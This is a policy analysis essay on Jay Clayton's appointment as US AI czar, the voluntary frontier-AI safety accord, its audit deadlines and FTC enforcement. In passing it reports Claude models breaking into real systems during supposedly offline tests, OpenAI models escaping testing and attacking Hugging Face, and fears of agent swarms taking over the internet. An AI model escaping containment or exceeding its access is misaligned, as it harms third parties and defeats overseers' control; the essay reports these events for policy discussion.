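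At his hearing, Clayton described a limited role for ODNI, comparing it to a board of directors, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk. He said the other 17 agencies needed "a focal point for coordination" and somewhere to resolve conflicts. But he said ODNI should pull back where it had begun to run operations, because "it's difficult to be both operations and oversight". He also wanted the office to remain "fairly lean" and to rely on the agencies' reports.

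That would also describe a czar's job fairly well. If Clayton applies the same idea to AI, he will leave the NSA and other specialists to test models and regulators to enforce laws. This view of government might appeal to a president who wants coordination without a new agency. But this argument is about Clayton's approach to management, which he did not learn from intelligence work. He says he also used it at the SEC and the Justice Department.

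The comparison with a board is also limited because a company's board can usually replace its chief executive, but Clayton cannot dismiss Lutnick or the Pentagon's technology chief. Clayton's authority over both officials comes from Trump.

Cuts to the office are a bigger problem for the security view. In August 2025 Gabbard announced a plan to halve its staff and fold several specialist centers into other parts of the organisation. One center combined intelligence on cyber threats, and another worked on biosecurity and the spread of weapons, two of the subjects on which an AI czar would most want help. At the hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Clayton to restore the centers, but he promised only to assess whether they needed more resources, focus or coordination. Gabbard had also abolished a group that studied long-term trends in technology. When Bennet asked Clayton to bring it back,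 Clayton agreed only to review the office's effectiveness.

Pulte then made the further cuts that Trump wanted. It would be strange for Trump to spend the summer shrinking an office he considered superfluous and then choose its director for the office's expertise. But most of that expertise may lie in the intelligence agencies, which Clayton can still call on. Or Trump may have valued the title for how it looked. Putting his intelligence chief in charge would signal that he took AI seriously without committing him to any regulation. Trump has not said so, but the signal would have been useful with elections a month away and many voters worried about AI.

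### Which risks a security framing favors

Whatever Trump's reasons, putting an intelligence official in charge may affect which risks get attention. Cyberattacks are likely to come first, because the June order already made them the test of whether a model was dangerous. China would probably come next. Clayton was interested in China before he was interested in AI. At the SEC he worked on the risks of investing in Chinese companies, and in 2023 he testified to a House committee about China's threat to American financial stability.

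Biological threats are a less certain priority, because the benchmark in the June order measures cyber capabilities. A model could be dangerously good at biology and still fall below the order's threshold. Intelligence agencies do track biological threats, though, and an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen is a security concern.

Some people who want stronger oversight see advantages in this approach. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order ruled out mandatory licensing but began to build a government benchmark for when a model becomes dangerous, which a licensing system would need. The center considers this a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order. Security may also be the only argument for oversight that this administration would accept. It had spent more than a year attacking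 AI regulation, but concern about Mythos changed its policy within months.

The objection is that officials will neglect harms that don't look like attacks. In her account of the shift away from ethics, Goldman quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, who feared that model evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". Chowdhury was talking about the misuse of evaluations, not about consumers or workers. But her point that evaluations are a policy tool also raises the question of whose problems officials choose to evaluate. A cyber benchmark would not detect a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice or a model that puts thousands of office workers out of a job.

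The fight over data centers shows how this could happen. After the July hearing, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, asked Clayton whether it was plausible that China and other adversaries were campaigning to discourage data center construction. Clayton replied that he knew of no intelligence on the subject but committed to having the agencies monitor foreign propaganda. Foreign governments may well be trying to stir up the debate, but most voters who oppose data centers presumably have their own reasons, and an intelligence chief is poorly placed to address them.

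This risk is not yet an established effect. Fortune reported that Trump's list of people to consult includes consumers and religious groups, who are not the usual contacts of an intelligence agency. Gold found that the task force was concentrating on current law, which covers fraud and unsafe products as well as hacking. Trump would have had little reason to ask for those consultations or that focus on current law if he had wanted only a security czar.

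Secrecy is a more immediate concern. The benchmark is classified, so companies may need staff with security clearances to discuss their own results, and outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold makes sense. On October 13, nine days after Clayton's appointment, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

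Clayton inherited this arrangement, and a czar could in principle push for more openness. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test for hacking ability might help attackers or make it easier for companies to game the results. But that is a stronger reason to withhold the test questions than the rules companies are supposed to follow. As SEC chairman, Clayton had regulated public companies through published rules.

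## The view that Trump chose a former regulator to apply existing law

Clayton was new to intelligence in 2026, but he had spent most of his career advising companies on securities law or enforcing it. On this view, Trump chose him for that background. Trump had resisted calls for new AI rules but still needed someone to police AI companies. Clayton had already applied securities laws from the 1930s to another new technology, digital tokens.

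*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 19 that the group, which had only just adopted its charter, was focusing on current law. This is the main evidence for the view, but it is weak evidence of why Trump chose Clayton because it came after the appointment. However, Trump had already promised in a September 19 post to rely on the existing justice system, so the approach predated his appointment of Clayton and could have been a reason for it.

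### Current law, a new statute or a license

Suppose a company assures customers that its AI model will not break into other people's computers, and the model then does so. Under current law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, could investigate whether the assurance was deceptive. The victims could also sue. Any investigation or lawsuit would come after the model's release, and probably after the harm.

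Congress could instead require every developer of advanced models to test for this danger and publish the results, regardless of what the developer had told its customers. A licensing agency would go further by barring developers from releasing a model until officials approved it. In May, Kevin Hassett compared AI models to drugs, which suggested a similar approach.

Relying on current law suits Trump because it requires no votes in Congress and no new agency. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing of the accord. An AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), described the task force in similar terms.

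The administration had considered a middle course, a self-regulatory organization for developers of the most advanced models. Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for one, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stockbrokers already have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for its members under the SEC's supervision. Clayton would have known that arrangement well from his time as SEC chairman.

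So far the FTC has done the most visible work under existing law. It opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer, according to *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC. It is investigating whether the companies committed "unfair or deceptive acts", which the FTC Act forbids. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) points out that the investigation became public one day after the companies signed the accord. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

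Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that an investigation like this could turn companies' voluntary safety statements into evidence against them. His example is a set of tests in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A setup mistake had left the test machines online, and three models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July.

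This mismatch alone would probably not count as deception, because a company that instructs a model is not making a promise to consumers. But if a company had told customers that it always tested its models in isolation, the FTC could compare that statement with the company's logs.

Even then, punishment could take years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically gets the company to accept an order and seeks penalties if the company later violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

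The effect of existing law also depends heavily on who enforces it, because the same law can serve opposite ends. The FTC can use the law against deception to discipline AI companies or to discourage them from following state regulation. It has proposed a policy statement warning companies that they risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

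### How Clayton's SEC applied old law to digital tokens

Clayton's best-known experience with this method began with The DAO, a failed investment fund that ran as software on Ethereum, a shared public ledger known as a blockchain. In the spring of 2016, the fund sold about 1.15 billion tokens for cryptocurrency then worth about $150 million. Token holders were to vote on which projects it funded and receive a share of the profits. In June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted about a third of the money, though Ethereum's users later altered the ledger so that investors could recover it.

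The SEC published its *Report of Investigation* on The DAO in July 2017, less than three months after Clayton became chairman, so the staff must have done much of the work before he arrived. The SEC considered whether the tokens were securities, which would have required the sellers to register the sale and give investors detailed disclosures unless an exemption applied.

No statute mentioned tokens, so the SEC relied on a 1946 Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* Howey sold strips of a Florida orange grove to buyers, most of whom had the company tend the trees and market the fruit. The court held that the arrangement was an "investment contract", a type of security, because buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts.

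The SEC found that The DAO's buyers had likewise put in something of value and hoped for a return. They could vote, but only on proposals approved by "curators" chosen by the company behind the project, and they were too scattered and anonymous to exercise much control. They therefore depended on the company and its curators, and the SEC concluded that the tokens were securities. It brought no charges but used the report to warn others that calling something a token would not exempt it from securities law.

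In December 2017 the SEC stopped a $15 million initial coin offering (ICO), or public token sale, by Munchee, which made a restaurant-review app. Munchee refunded its buyers and paid no penalty. Two months later Clayton told senators, "I believe every ICO I've seen is a security." In 2019 the SEC sued the messaging company Telegram over a $1.7 billion token sale. After a judge blocked Telegram from distributing the tokens, the company agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

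The SEC got these results without waiting for Congress. It was harder to establish which tokens the law did not cover. In June 2018 a senior SEC official, William Hinman, said in a speech that ether, Ethereum's currency, was not a security because its network had become sufficiently decentralised, but he was speaking for himself, not the commission. The staff's *Framework for "Investment Contract" Analysis of Digital Assets* (2019) then listed dozens of considerations. It wasn't binding and did not specify how much weight each one carried, so a company could read it carefully and still not know whether its token was legal.

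The SEC sued Ripple Labs and two of its executives on December 22, 2020, a day before Clayton left office. The company had been selling a token called XRP since 2013. In its announcement, *SEC Charges Ripple and Two Executives with Conducting $1.3 Billion Unregistered Securities Offering*, the agency accused them of depriving buyers of the disclosures that registration would have required.

In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled partly for each side. She found that Ripple had broken the law by selling about $729 million of XRP directly to institutions, because those buyers knew they were funding Ripple and expected its work to raise the price. But she found that its sales on public exchanges were not securities sales, because buyers there could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller. Later that month another judge in the same courthouse rejected that distinction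 in a case about a different company's tokens.

The SEC dropped its claims against the two executives, and in August 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to pay about $125 million and not to violate the registration rules again. Both sides appealed. In 2025 the SEC, by then under Trump's appointees, joined Ripple in asking her to lift the order and cut the penalty to $50 million. She refused, and both sides dropped their appeals that August. The penalty and the order stayed in place, and no appeals court ruled on the dispute over sales on exchanges.

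Eight years had passed since the DAO report. A similar delay would be worse for AI, where companies release new models every few months. Regulators also have weaker law to apply to AI. Once the SEC could establish that a token was a security, detailed rules on registration and disclosure applied to it. For AI models, the FTC Act provides only a general ban on unfairness and deception. The accord is partly an attempt to supply the details by agreement.

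### What the companies promised in the accord

The accord has six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and Trump published it on Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

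- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
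- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them without waiting for legislation.

The accord has no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The headline of PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) criticized the lack of enforcement. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act.

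A broken promise could still have legal consequences under other laws. For years the FTC has treated companies that ignore their own privacy policies as deceiving their customers, and it could try the same argument with safety commitments. Shareholders of a listed company might sue if the company misled them about its controls.

Corporate lawyers seem to take the risk seriously. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The firm expects more congressional hearings and subpoenas after the Democrats' election victories in November. Voluntary commitments may therefore matter more once officials with legal powers ask whether companies kept them.

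But this works best against a company that has made a specific claim. It would be hard to prove that a company lied about having "internal controls" when almost any procedure might qualify.

### The dates set on December 3

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when Clayton's task force met the six signatories. Two articles describe what the White House announced afterwards: *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

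By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies commit only to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Because of these dates, anyone can check in January whether a company has done nothing, by asking which auditor it hired and where its plan is. But the pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could still meet its deadline by hiring a firm on December 31 and agreeing on a small first assignment.

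The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor may therefore have to agree on the scope of its work before it knows what standards it will be checking against. The reason may be practical, since an experienced auditor could help a company see what its standards should cover, but an auditor that helps write the standards is no longer fully independent when it judges them.

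### How far this resembles the rules for listed companies

The four layers look much like the arrangements American law requires of publicly traded companies. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made managers responsible for controls over financial reporting and tightened the rules for auditors and boards. The SEC enforces much of the act.

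| The accord | Date set on December 3 | Nearest equivalent for listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Plan by December 31; minimum standards by January 31 | Managers maintain controls over financial reporting and assess them every year |
| Internal team that checks the controls | December 31 | Internal audit department, which the New York Stock Exchange requires |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31; no date for finishing | Registered accounting firm audits the accounts and, at larger companies, the controls |
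| Independent board committee | Companies "aim" for a meeting by January 31 | Independent audit committee hires and oversees the auditor |

Several writers have connected AI oversight with accounting, though they did not credit Clayton with the idea. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, argued twelve days before the signing that AI companies needed independent standard-setting and auditing more than a regulator under White House control (Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). The accord includes auditing but lets the companies set the standards. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, contrasts the accord with financial reporting, where standards for auditors are established. The closer match with Sarbanes-Oxley is an inference, as is the suggestion that it made a former SEC chairman attractive.

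Clayton knew this system. In December 2017, his SEC replaced the entire board of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. In March 2020, it exempted many companies with annual revenue below $100 million from having an outside auditor attest to their controls. He was willing to lighten audit requirements when he thought they cost too much, which would have reassured a president who dislikes regulation.

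But an AI company can ignore the accord without facing requirements or penalties like those for financial audits. A listed company cannot opt out of an audit. Its chief executive must certify its financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Its auditor must register with the oversight board and generally may not design the financial systems it audits.

The accord also does not define who may assess an AI company, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. An assessor might have helped design the controls, or might agree to leave the main risks out of its review. Desai's firm would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap she describes is easy to verify. Another auditor's commentary, Federal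 News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that without rules, careless auditors could undercut careful ones. AI companies may well prefer the cheaper and more lenient report.

Accountants also have long agreed on what they are checking. They can compare a reported sale with a contract, an invoice and a bank payment, and accounting standards set out when a company may count the money as revenue. An AI auditor can confirm that a company ran a test for dangerous behavior, but it is much harder to confirm that the test would have caught a dangerous model, because there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is.

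In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. He was writing about the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, but his warning also applies to oversight under existing law.

The comparison has some merit. Many American companies hired outside auditors before federal law required it in the 1930s, and accountants developed much of their practice in that period. The accord leaves room for legislation to follow voluntary commitments in the same way. But financial auditing became reliable partly because Congress made it compulsory, and this White House chose the accord as an alternative to regulation.

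### Whether his record as a regulator explains the choice

The timing weakens this explanation, because the two main parts of the existing-law approach were in place before Trump named Clayton. The FTC had opened its investigation in the summer, and the companies signed the accord five days before the appointment. Clayton attended the lunch on the day of the signing, but nobody has reported that he helped write the accord. Trump may have picked a former regulator to run the existing-law approach, or Clayton may have inherited a policy that happened to suit him.

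The December deadlines are better evidence of what Clayton brought to the job. Within two months, his task force turned a vague promise into a list of tasks with dates. That is ordinary work for a regulator, but a capable official from another background could have done the same.

As AI czar, Clayton also has much less power over companies than he had at the SEC. Token companies paid attention to the DAO report because the SEC could sue them, which an AI czar can't do. If Trump had mainly wanted to enforce current law, the FTC chairman, who joined the task force under Clayton, would have been a more obvious choice to lead it.

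Clayton's SEC record includes the Ripple suit, and Trump's own appointees had tried to cut the penalty in that case by more than half. Trump may have approved of Clayton's general method of applying existing law but disliked that case. It seems at least as likely that he valued Clayton's standing as a Wall Street lawyer whom chief executives would take seriously, and gave little thought to how Clayton had used the law.

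## The view that Clayton was a convenient choice who would not slow AI

Sceptics can accept that Trump trusted Clayton and that Clayton knew something about secrets and regulation, yet doubt that either was decisive. On their account, Trump had a political problem in September because voters were worried about AI and some of the people building it wanted to slow down, but he did not. Clayton already worked for him, could start within days and had just argued on television against a pause. Appointing him let Trump show concern while placing little burden on the industry.

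Trump would be unlikely to admit to this motive, so the case for it has to rest on the timing of the appointment, his statements about AI at the time, and how little the appointment committed him to.

### Calls for a slowdown, and Trump's "hoax" posts

The alarm had been building since July, when experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's secure testing spaces, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and AI models. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

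Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that weekend. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk also joined the calls. By Monday, September 14, share prices had fallen on the prospect of fewer orders for chips and construction materials. That day the UN's human rights chief called for urgent action, and Microsoft published a code of conduct under which AI models should remain subordinate to humanity, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

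Trump answered the same day with six posts on Truth Social. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", wilder than the Russia investigation of his first term, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, during an interview on stage in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

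Along with his insults, Trump wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers, because a slowdown would squander America's lead. But the day before, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered China, and had singled out Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. The warning suggests that China had its own reasons to discuss limits, though it doesn't refute Trump, since a minister who fears American models might well welcome an American pause.

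Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". They might want regulation because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and it would lose less if a rule bound them all. His suspicion is still reasonable up to a point, since large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would put a small competitor out of business.

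David Sacks's position is less clear. Basu reports that Sacks blamed the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he backed the idea of a slowdown and quotes him telling tech leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Perhaps he meant that companies were free to slow down and should leave the government out of it. The voluntary accord of September 29 fits that position. But rivals that agree to slow down together may want government permission, because competition law restricts agreements to limit output.

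Some members of Congress wanted much more. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September 23 bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The bill had little chance of passing because Congress appeared deadlocked on AI. The congressional elections on November 3, in which data centers had become a major issue, were a more immediate threat to Trump.

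Trump announced the AI Force and the search for a czar five days after the "hoax" posts. In the same announcement he promised not to hinder AI, so he had not changed his mind about the danger. Sceptics can reasonably suspect he had noticed that voters were still afraid of AI.

### What the appointment cost

Choosing Clayton took little time or effort. The Senate had confirmed him as DNI in July, and he did not need a second vote to become czar. A technology investor might have spent weeks selling shares, while Clayton had already made the financial disclosures required for a Senate-confirmed job. Trump said on September 29 that he wanted someone within three or four days, and he announced Clayton in five. Trump's remark to Curi that Clayton was "right here" is the best single piece of evidence that he chose Clayton for convenience, though it was an offhand answer to a prompt.

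The appointment also gave Trump time, because Clayton's group had 120 days to report and its conclusions would arrive about three months after the elections. On the day of the announcement, NPR said it was unclear what the choice meant for the AI industry. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. This vagueness would have helped a president who wanted to reassure voters without alarming investors.

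However, insiders such as Kupor, Cairncross and Michael were also convenient choices, and Trump was very unlikely to choose anyone who favored a slowdown. Clayton's opposition to a pause made him acceptable, but it does little to explain why Trump preferred him to those insiders.

The sceptics' case is stronger if Trump also needed someone who would look independent of the industry. Palihapitiya, Krishnan, Kupor and Michael had Silicon Valley backgrounds and would have done little to reassure voters who distrusted AI companies. Clayton, a lawyer with a serious title, would have looked independent, as would Cairncross and Bessent, though Bessent did not want the job. Clayton had told senators in July that he saw AI much as Bessent did, so Trump could choose him over Bessent without changing his policy.

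On this view, Clayton's reputation mattered mainly for how it would look. The convenience argument is therefore more compatible with the others than it first appears, since Trump may have trusted Clayton, liked how appointing an intelligence chief would sound and been in a hurry, all at once.

Industry leaders also disagreed about how fast AI should develop, so it is too simple to say that the appointment spared "the industry". Nvidia sells more chips when companies build faster, and Huang thought the risks were overblown. Amodei and Altman had asked for a slower pace, so if Clayton's appointment meant no slowdown, it suited them less than it suited Huang.

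### How firmly Clayton opposed slowing down

In his CNBC interview, Clayton rejected a pause, saying other countries would keep developing AI. Amodei had called only for slower development, which an official could accept while still rejecting a pause.

On the pace of development, though, Clayton sounded closer to Trump than to Amodei. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, according to The News International. He argued that falling behind would increase the risks from known and unknown adversaries. Altman had written three weeks earlier that competition was no excuse for recklessness.

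Clayton's argument works best for foreign hacking, where a stronger American model can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. It works much less well for accidents, since being ahead of China did not prevent an American company's own models from attacking Hugging Face.

Clayton did not rule out regulation either. He told the Journal that his group would review current law and explore what Congress might do. He expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance, where firms created risk models with the Federal Reserve and the SEC.

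The history of those models gives some reason for concern. In 2004 the SEC began letting large investment banks that volunteered for its supervision use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Five banks joined. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers had collapsed, Bear Stearns had been sold in a rescue, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, ended the program and said the crisis had made clear that voluntary regulation did not work. Clayton had nothing to do with the program but presumably knows about it.

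Trump's administration intervened in AI in June, when he had no czar, which is a good reply to the charge that he wanted one who would leave AI alone. It set up government testing of new models and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Those measures went beyond light regulation. In his September posts, Trump took credit for having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

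That boast also suggests that he prefers to control AI case by case. If a strong president is the only guardrail, a czar with no legal powers can act only when the president backs him. Case-by-case decisions are hard to predict and can go wrong. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

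The June order also shows how hard it is to delay a model's release under Trump. He rejected an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days to review a model before release, because he thought it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center, citing press reports, adds that Sacks helped persuade him to hold off and dropped his opposition once the period had been cut to 30 days. Sacks had already left the White House by then. A czar who wanted longer reviews would have to overcome the same objection, so Clayton's own views may matter less than those of the people Trump consults.

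The administration also had practical reasons to want a coordinator. In August, CyberScoop reported on a letter from five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. The senators thought the administration had been too passive when OpenAI's models escaped and had overstepped when it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it encouraged customers to adopt Chinese models. Even the president's critics could therefore see a use for someone who would make policy more consistent, though the elections may also have influenced the timing.

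### Doubts about his experience

When Trump made him AI czar, Clayton had spent two months in intelligence and had no known technical background in AI. His closest qualifications were an engineering degree and his law firm's cybersecurity practice. Trump could easily have found someone with more expertise if he had wanted it, which supports the view that Clayton was a convenient choice.

But the job is mostly coordination, which depends more on judgment and access to the president than on the ability to train a model. Sacks had considerable influence on policy even though he was an investor, not an AI researcher.

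This reply has limits. Suppose government testers conclude that a model can break into hospital computers, and its developer answers that they misread the results. Clayton wouldn't need to repeat the test, but he would need to know what to ask and whom to believe. That is harder in an unfamiliar field, especially when many of the people who understand the model best work for the company that wants to release it.

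The Brennan Center expects disputes of this kind and notes that the administration has weakened the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would help resolve them. The agency shares responsibility for setting up the tests, but it has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. That leaves fewer good advisers for Clayton, who needs them because he is a generalist.

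The early approval that Gold found in Washington does not show whether Clayton would slow AI, because an official can spend the first two weeks on meetings and a charter without having to decide whether a model is dangerous.

### Doubts about his independence

Some critics worried more about Clayton's loyalty to Trump. When Trump nominated him as DNI in June, Sean Vitka, executive director of the campaign group Demand Progress, called him a "partisan hatchet man" (Common Dreams, *Warner and Himes Gush Over Trump's Epstein Hatchet Man Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vitka mainly cited Clayton's 2025 assignment from Attorney General Pam Bondi to carry out Trump's order to investigate Democrats' ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Legal experts warned that the investigation could become a pretext for withholding government files on Epstein.

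Demand Progress also accused Clayton of encouraging conspiracy theories about voter fraud. After elections in California, he had said that "the American people are right to question it". He was supporting a suspicion that Trump had promoted for years, though he did not say in that remark that anyone had committed fraud.

Robert Kuttner, co-editor of the liberal magazine The American Prospect, objected to Clayton's ties to Wall Street. Kuttner (2026) wrote that Clayton was more polished than Pulte but "in key respects he is worse". He thought it perverse that another top intelligence official should come from Sullivan & Cromwell, where Allen Dulles had been a lawyer before he ran the CIA in the 1950s.

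Both men were reacting to Clayton's selection for the intelligence job, and Vitka's group was in a fight over surveillance. Some Democrats disagreed at the time. Jim Himes expected Clayton to be "a terrific DNI". Senator Mark Warner called him "a capable public servant" who still deserved rigorous questioning (*Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Jay Clayton*, 2026).

At the hearing, Clayton avoided saying plainly who had won the 2020 election. Al Majalla's *Jay Clayton* found no evidence there that he would politicise intelligence, but it concluded that when an established fact clashed with Trump's politics, his default was "the least confrontational formulation".

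That habit matters for AI because Clayton may have to warn Trump about a danger that Trump has called a hoax. If the intelligence agencies decided that a new model could escape its developer's control and copy itself across the internet, Clayton might describe the danger to Trump as a cybersecurity problem and leave out any talk of AI taking over.

A tactful adviser may well achieve more with Trump than a blunt one. Security arguments persuaded him to act in June, while Amodei's essay mostly brought Amodei abuse. But private tact does not help Congress or the public, who would need Clayton to state the danger plainly. His answers about 2020 give them some reason to doubt that he would.

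### One official, two jobs

Officials were already discussing keeping Clayton as DNI, according to CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say*. Keeping him there avoided another confirmation fight and another vacancy at an office that had changed hands twice since May. It also gave a large new task to someone who was still learning the DNI job.

Clayton had told senators that he would review the office's effectiveness, and he was trying to get Congress to restore Section 702. A foreign crisis could also come at any time, and one in January would leave him less time for the AI report.

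The "scaled-back organization" that an official described to Axios in June may have made holding both jobs look more manageable, but a smaller staff also leaves Clayton fewer people to delegate to. Trump was also willing to consider Bessent, who would have had the same difficulty combining the AI job with running the Treasury. Trump evidently did not think the AI job needed anyone's full attention, which is some of the better evidence that he did not regard it as a major new post.

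The other difficulty is that Clayton is an intelligence chief. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, observed that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. American law and executive orders have long limited what intelligence agencies may do at home, largely because of past spying on American citizens. Some of the groups that Trump wanted the task force to consult may therefore be reluctant to speak freely to him. Demand Progress, for instance, campaigns against the surveillance powers that Clayton wants Congress to renew.

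AI companies have a similar reason to be careful, because huge numbers of people have private conversations with their chatbots, and intelligence agencies could find those records valuable. Anthropic, which fell out with the Pentagon partly over mass surveillance, now has to discuss safety policy with an official who also oversees intelligence collection.

Chairing a policy group gives Clayton no new right to anyone's data, and the existing limits on his agencies still apply. He could reduce the problem by using separate staff for the AI work and promising not to pass on what companies and citizens tell him, though an official from the Commerce Department would not have needed to make that promise.

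## What the task force's design says about the competing explanations

The design of the Super Intelligence Force is only indirect evidence of why Trump chose Clayton, because a president can pick someone for one reason and let his staff design the job for another. Nobody has reported who chose the group's members or wrote its charter, and Clayton may have helped with both. Still, the four explanations imply different things about the group, and after two months some of these can be checked.

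The explanations part on three points:

- **Whether Trump chose the man or the office.** A president who wanted a trusted problem-solver or a former regulator chose Clayton himself. A president who saw AI as a security matter chose the director of national intelligence, whoever that happened to be. If convenience decided it, neither mattered much.
- **Whether security leads the agenda.** It should if Trump wanted an intelligence chief for his knowledge of threats.
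- **Whether the work will bind AI companies.** Sceptics expect that it won't. A regulator who relies on existing law should eventually enforce it against someone.

### Who runs the task force

Early reports disagreed about who was in charge. On the day of the announcement, Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Clayton and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson would "head up" the group. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* reported that Trump had named Clayton its head. An equal role for Ferguson would have supported the regulator explanation, because Trump would have paired his intelligence chief with the official who enforces consumer protection law.

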